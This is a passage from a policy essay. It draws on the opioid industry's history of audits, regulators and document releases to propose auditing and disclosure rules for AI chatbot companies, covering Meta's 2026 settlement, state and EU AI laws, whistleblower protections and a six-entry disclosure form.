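Outsiders who know which signals to ask for still need to see them in time and be able to act on them. An auditor could see them in confidence, a regulator could receive them by law, or the company could publish them. The opioid industry experienced all three, and each had a different weakness:

| Who sees the records | Main strength | What went wrong with opioids |
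|---|---|---|
| A confidential auditor | Can follow a clue through raw data, emails and interviews | Reviewers checked Purdue's marketing while it was deceiving the DEA |
| A regulator | Can demand changes and impose penalties | The DEA had the shipment records and responded slowly |
| The public | Can keep looking after officials lose interest | Most of the documents came out decades late |

After Purdue's 2007 plea, a corporate integrity agreement required the company to hire an independent organisation to review its marketing. Yet Purdue was conspiring against the DEA the whole time the agreement was in force. The reviewers' job was to check promotion against the agreement, and a representative can follow every rule about what to tell doctors while visiting a doctor who supplies drug dealers.

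Manufacturers and distributors had to report their shipments of tightly controlled drugs to the DEA, so it could see which counties were receiving improbable numbers of pills without needing a reviewer inside the companies. In 2019 the Department of Justice's inspector general concluded that the agency had been slow to respond to the growth in diversion and had made poor use of its own data. Between 2002 and 2013 the DEA had let the production quota for oxycodone rise by about 400 percent.

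### Remedies that change the incentive

Some opioid settlements removed an incentive instead of exposing it. Knoa Pharma, Purdue's successor, still sells OxyContin but is barred from promoting opioids. According to PharmaVoice, it also cannot lobby or base pay on opioid sales. Knoa Pharma (2026) announced that Steve Bullock, a former governor of Montana, would monitor its compliance with a court injunction. Nobody on its two boards has worked for Purdue, but its interim chief executive, Marc Kesselman, was Purdue's chief legal officer.

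Mallinckrodt accepted similar terms in its own bankruptcy. According to *The Opioid Industry Documents Archive* (Alexander and Tasker, 2024), the company may not reward or discipline sales staff based on how many opioids they sell, or use coupons or rebates to increase demand. It must also watch for suspicious orders from its customers' customers.

A similar rule for AI companies would ban bonuses based on minutes of use or return visits. That would be easy to check, but it would also stop a company from rewarding staff who made a chatbot more useful. Knoa can accept its ban because it belongs to a nonprofit foundation and has no investors expecting sales to grow. A disclosure rule is milder, since it lets the company keep the bonus as long as outsiders can see it.

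### Thirty million documents

Purdue Pharma (2025) agreed in its bankruptcy plan to release the 13 million documents it had produced in earlier investigations and lawsuits, and an estimated 20 million more. They come from the files of more than 200 people, including all the Sacklers who had been directors or employees. Some are emails from the 1990s.

An unpaid oversight board with a $39 million budget will direct the release of Purdue's documents. The board has 14 members, according to Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*. No current or former Purdue director, officer, employee or lawyer may serve on it. The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University will keep the documents in their existing archive of opioid industry records.

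The most interesting documents may be those Purdue had withheld as confidential legal advice. The company agreed to waive attorney-client privilege for hundreds of thousands of them, mostly written before May 2014. They cover sales strategy, sales staff pay, the Evolve to Excellence campaign and compliance with the integrity agreement, as well as the legal department's reviews of suspicious doctors and its advice on Practice Fusion. These records may show why Purdue resumed visits to doctors its own staff had reported.

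But these documents will stay sealed until six months after the last major lawsuit ends or until May 2032, whichever comes first. Purdue's talks with the U.S. Department of Justice from 2015 onwards about settlement or cooperation will stay confidential permanently.

The states had won most of these terms long before the plan took effect. In July 2021, *Mediator's Report* (Chapman, 2021) described an agreement to expand the release to tens of millions of documents and about 13 categories of privileged material. The Supreme Court later rejected the wider bankruptcy deal, so the release had to wait for a new one.

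| Record | Period it covers | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to doctors | August 2013 onwards | From September 2014 |
| Pill shipments | 2006 to 2012 | July 2019 |
| McKinsey's opioid work | 2004 to 2019 | After its 2021 settlement |
| Purdue's ordinary files | 1990s to February 2018 | In stages, ideally every quarter, as the oversight board receives them; the board is due to have them all by May 2027 |
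| Purdue's privileged files | Mostly before May 2014 | As late as 2032, or after |

The archive is already an example of what a company's own files can add. Mallinckrodt presented itself as a leader in preventing diversion, but researchers using its documents found that it had filled 53 million orders for controlled substances over nine years, flagged 37,817 of them as suspicious, and stopped and reported only 33 before diversion could occur. The company could also see where the pills went from "chargeback" data, which drug makers receive when distributors claim back discounts. Alexander and Tasker, who run the archive, write that Mallinckrodt used the data to find sales targets.

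The archive also holds more than 114,000 McKinsey documents, released under the firm's $573 million settlement with states, according to UCSF's *New Documents Show McKinsey's Role in Opioid Epidemic*. UCSF's older tobacco archive, online since 2002, suggests what may follow. Researchers have based more than 1,100 publications on it, some of which helped change health policy. This record is a strong case for publishing old documents, but the policies came too late for most of the smokers described in the tobacco files.

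### Payments and pill shipments

The federal database of payments to doctors makes information public much sooner than an archive does. Hadland and colleagues used it to compare opioid marketing across counties. Congress ordered the database in 2010, and companies began collecting the data in August 2013, but OxyContin had already been on sale for 18 years when the government published the first figures in September 2014.

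The evidence that disclosure changed behaviour is mixed. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) studied an earlier disclosure law in Massachusetts by comparing doctors near the state's borders with doctors in neighbouring states. After the law, the Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics than the others. The study didn't cover opioids.

*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021) found that national disclosure reduced monthly payments by only about 2 percent on average. The reduction was smaller for heavily marketed drugs, and for doctors who prescribed a lot or had received the most money, which is where payments probably mattered most. Purdue did not stop sending representatives to promote opioids until February 2018, when it was facing a wave of lawsuits.

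By contrast, the DEA had the shipment records from the start, but the public didn't get them until a court order released them in July 2019. The Washington Post then reported that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Each distributor could see its own deliveries to a town but not its competitors', so only the DEA could have noticed that several ordinary-looking orders added up to far too many pills. An AI company can see how much each user relies on its chatbot without a regulator's help.

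### The auditor inside Meta

Meta's August 2026 settlement tests confidential auditing at a company that depends on engagement. Fifty-one attorneys general joined the main agreement, and Texas negotiated its own. Meta guaranteed about $12 billion over ten years and promised roughly $5 billion more if its rivals accept comparable terms.

Teenagers may use Instagram and Facebook for two hours a day in total and not at all between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limits tighten to one hour a day and no use between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Private messages are exempt.

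Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is a fair reason to want the same rules for everyone, but common rules would also protect Meta from losing users to TikTok and YouTube, as Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*. Meta says the extra money depends on TikTok and YouTube. The agreement also requires Snap to adopt the product rules, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

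An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, will check Meta's compliance. The auditor may interview staff and examine raw data, internal documents and messages relevant to the promised changes. The auditor's work ends shortly after a fifth final report. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness but need not follow the auditor's other recommendations.

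It is less clear how much the public will learn. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit founded by people who had worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026) says the auditor must publish summaries of its findings. Both could be right. If so, parents would read the auditor's conclusions without the data behind them. Protiviti sells audit services, so it has an interest in presenting audits as the future, but its reading could still be correct.

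The more important limit is the auditor's task. Meta promised time limits, age checks and other protections, and the auditor examines how it carries them out. The Illinois Attorney General says the audit also covers how well they work. But Meta did not promise to change what its bonuses reward or to explain why it rejected safety features. An auditor who came across a message about either would have no clear duty to pursue it. The auditor also has no access to privileged documents, which matters at a company whose lawyers, according to one judge, told researchers to remove or limit parts of their work.

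One term does address a gap Béjar described, the lack of any goal for finding children under 13. Meta must now certify each year how many of these children's accounts it has acted against, and the auditor must check the count. For the second and third years, Meta must also set a target and explain any shortfall. Because Meta chooses the target, the explanations may be more useful than the numbers.

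Emory University law professor Matthew Lawrence told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that the settlement was a Trojan horse for self-regulation. He complained that it required no real disclosure of harm and that he saw no monitoring of internal data. Lawrence had spent only an hour reading the agreement, and he seems to have missed that it gives the auditor access to raw data. His complaint about disclosure is stronger, because the published terms don't require Meta to report whether teenagers who use its apps more end up worse off.

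IAPP reports that Meta will also pay for an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. That data could help, but teenagers who hide their late-night scrolling may be the least likely to volunteer, so the foundation would need to compare its volunteers with Meta's users as a whole.

### What the AI rules would catch

Most rules that apply to AI companies concern what a chatbot does or what happens to its users, and few would reveal why the company designed it that way.

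| Rule | What it requires | Would it catch incentives or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Suicide protocols, break reminders for minors, and yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 | Some outcomes |
| New York's companion law | Suicide protocols and reminders that the chatbot is not human | Neither |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Published safety plans and reports of critical incidents | Catastrophic outcomes only |
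| The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry | Seven companies must answer questions about revenue, testing and harm | Both, but only once |
| The EU's ban on manipulative AI | No manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Mainly outcomes |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, yearly audits and data for approved researchers | Possibly both, for the services it covers |

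SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Every three hours, an operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. It must also publish how it responds to suicidal users and, from July 2027, report how often it referred users to a crisis service. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had become better at noticing, or that it had more users. Early drafts would also have required outside audits and restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the kind slot machines use. Legislators removed both provisions, which came closest to addressing the company's incentives.

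New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state can fine companies that ignore this rule, but the rule doesn't require them to report anything about their users or revenue.

SB 53 requires the largest developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so a model that made a million people slightly lonelier would not meet the definition.

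In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The FTC can demand such answers without suing anyone, but it can't publish trade secrets, and the process can be slow. A similar inquiry into social media and video companies began in December 2020 and didn't produce a staff report until September 2024, a period in which a chatbot company might release a dozen new models.

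Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so regulators don't have to prove intent, but they must show that the user would otherwise have decided differently. They would find that hard to show if a companion app held a lonely person's attention for ten more minutes each night.

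The Digital Services Act requires services that the European Commission has designated as very large to assess how their design affects users' mental wellbeing and to pay for an independent audit every year. They must publish the audit report but may leave out confidential parts. Approved researchers can request internal data, and the Commission's access rules give A/B test results as an example. A researcher who obtained those results could see whether a company kept choosing versions that increased use.

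But the act was written for platforms and search engines, so it covers a chatbot only if the Commission decides that the service fits one of those categories. Companies can also resist giving researchers access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

A form only captures answers to the questions on it, so regulators also need employees who can tell them what to ask. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

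Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and policies in question. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, even from a trusted evaluator, and an employee may honestly misjudge what they are allowed to share. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees now have a reason to be careful with outside testers.

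SB 53 would do little to help someone in this position. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Reports to METR aren't covered because it is neither a government authority nor part of the company. The law also wouldn't clearly protect a product analyst who found that a new version of a chatbot kept depressed teenagers up at night.

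Opioid whistleblowers had a stronger law, the False Claims Act, which lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money. Maria Guzman, a former Insys sales representative, sued under it in 2013, the year after the company's fentanyl spray went on sale. The law gave an insider a reason to come forward early, but the Department of Justice did not publicly take up claims of this kind against Insys until 2018. Such a suit depends on Medicare or another public programme having paid for the product, so the law would rarely cover a companion app.

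A narrower protection would be enough here. A law could name the people an employee may always speak to, such as the regulator and any auditor it has approved, and list the subjects covered, including engagement targets and research on users' wellbeing. The employee could then share records on those subjects without proving that anything illegal had happened. The company could still punish someone who gave its model designs to a competitor.

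### Trade secrets, private chats and auditors' fees

A company may object that disclosing engagement data would help its rivals. This objection is stronger for the method it used to train a model, which may well be a valuable secret, than for the fact that it pays product managers for return visits, which has little value as a secret.

The Purdue plan makes a similar distinction. It treats sales strategies and targeting data as open unless they contain specified secrets, such as the company's model of returns on rebates, and it protects some cost information for ten years. Drug distributors had also objected that releasing the shipment records would harm them commercially, but a federal appeals court doubted that such old figures could do much harm. Purdue no longer had a business to protect, whereas a competitor could learn what to copy from an AI company's latest test results. The AI company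 could give those results to a regulator immediately and publish them two years later.

Privacy is a better objection when outsiders want to read conversations. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. But auditors could use most of the useful records without reading any chats. They could run the calculations on the company's computers and take away only totals, leaving out groups so small that the totals could identify someone. They could also test how a chatbot treats vulnerable users by posing as one.

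American companies can also argue that a disclosure rule forces them to speak. Calvert reports that critics of the Meta settlement say some of its terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. Meta avoided that question by agreeing to the terms. Courts usually allow the government to require plain facts about a product, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against two California laws that required more. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to explain how they treated contested categories such as hate speech. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online services to give their opinion on whether their designs might harm children. A rule that required a company to publish the share of total use that comes from its heaviest users would be much safer in court than one that required it to say whether those users were addicted.

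The last objection is that an auditor paid by the company will go easy on it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

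The Digital Services Act takes only some of these precautions. It bars fees that depend on the result and stops an auditor from working for the same company for more than ten years, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. A better rule would fund audits through a fee on every large AI company and let the regulator assign the auditors. Harm from a chatbot is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so auditors would also need to follow a fixed method and have their work rechecked at random.

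### A minimum disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit into six entries. The last column shows what each would have contained for Purdue:

| Entry | What an AI company would report | What Purdue would have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Every bonus or team target that depends on use | An average bonus of $71,500 for sales representatives in 2001, against an average salary of $55,000 |
| Concentration | Share of use and revenue from the heaviest 1, 5 and 10 percent of users, before and after each major release | In 2013, about 350 prescribers in the top tenth of its prescription table |
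| Users at risk | Use by people the company's own systems had flagged, before and after each major release | An 86 percent fall in OxyContin prescriptions from Region Zero after the 2010 switch |
| Objections | Releases that staff opposed and safety features rejected after a test, with the results | Reported doctors who stayed on the list of sales targets |
| Research | Studies of harm that it planned, finished or stopped, with dates | The third phase of McKinsey's abuse project, shelved in March 2012 |
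| Sponsors | Payments from anyone who could influence the product's answers | $959,700 for the pain alert in Practice Fusion's software |

The regulator would receive all six entries every three months, and an auditor assigned by the regulator would check them against the raw data. The public would see the first three and the last once a year, along with the number of objections and stopped studies. A company could keep the third entry empty by flagging nobody, so the auditor should also survey a random sample of users about their sleep, mood and relationships, and compare their answers with how much they use the product.

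The third entry would have made the greatest difference. Purdue replaced its pill in August 2010, and its reports during 2011 would have shown prescriptions collapsing among doctors it already suspected. The government would then have known where much of the lost revenue had come from before McKinsey proposed a campaign to win it back. Outsiders instead learned of the collapse from criminal cases around a decade later.

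In 2000 the same form would have shown much less, because Purdue did not begin recording suspicious doctors until 2002. It would have shown that the company paid its representatives by volume and had no study to support its claim that OxyContin was less addictive than other pain medicines. Those facts would have given the FDA enough reason to ask for a study, but they would not have proved that Purdue was profiting from abuse. Premise 5 is therefore much stronger for 2011 than for the drug's first years.

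Publishing a revealing figure may not change anything. The General Accounting Office published the bonus figures in its 2003 report on OxyContin, and Purdue kept paying its representatives by volume. The regulator should therefore have to respond publicly within a fixed time whenever use by people at risk rises sharply or is found to account for a large share of revenue. Under this rule, the DEA would have had to explain in writing why it approved a record oxycodone quota in 2013.
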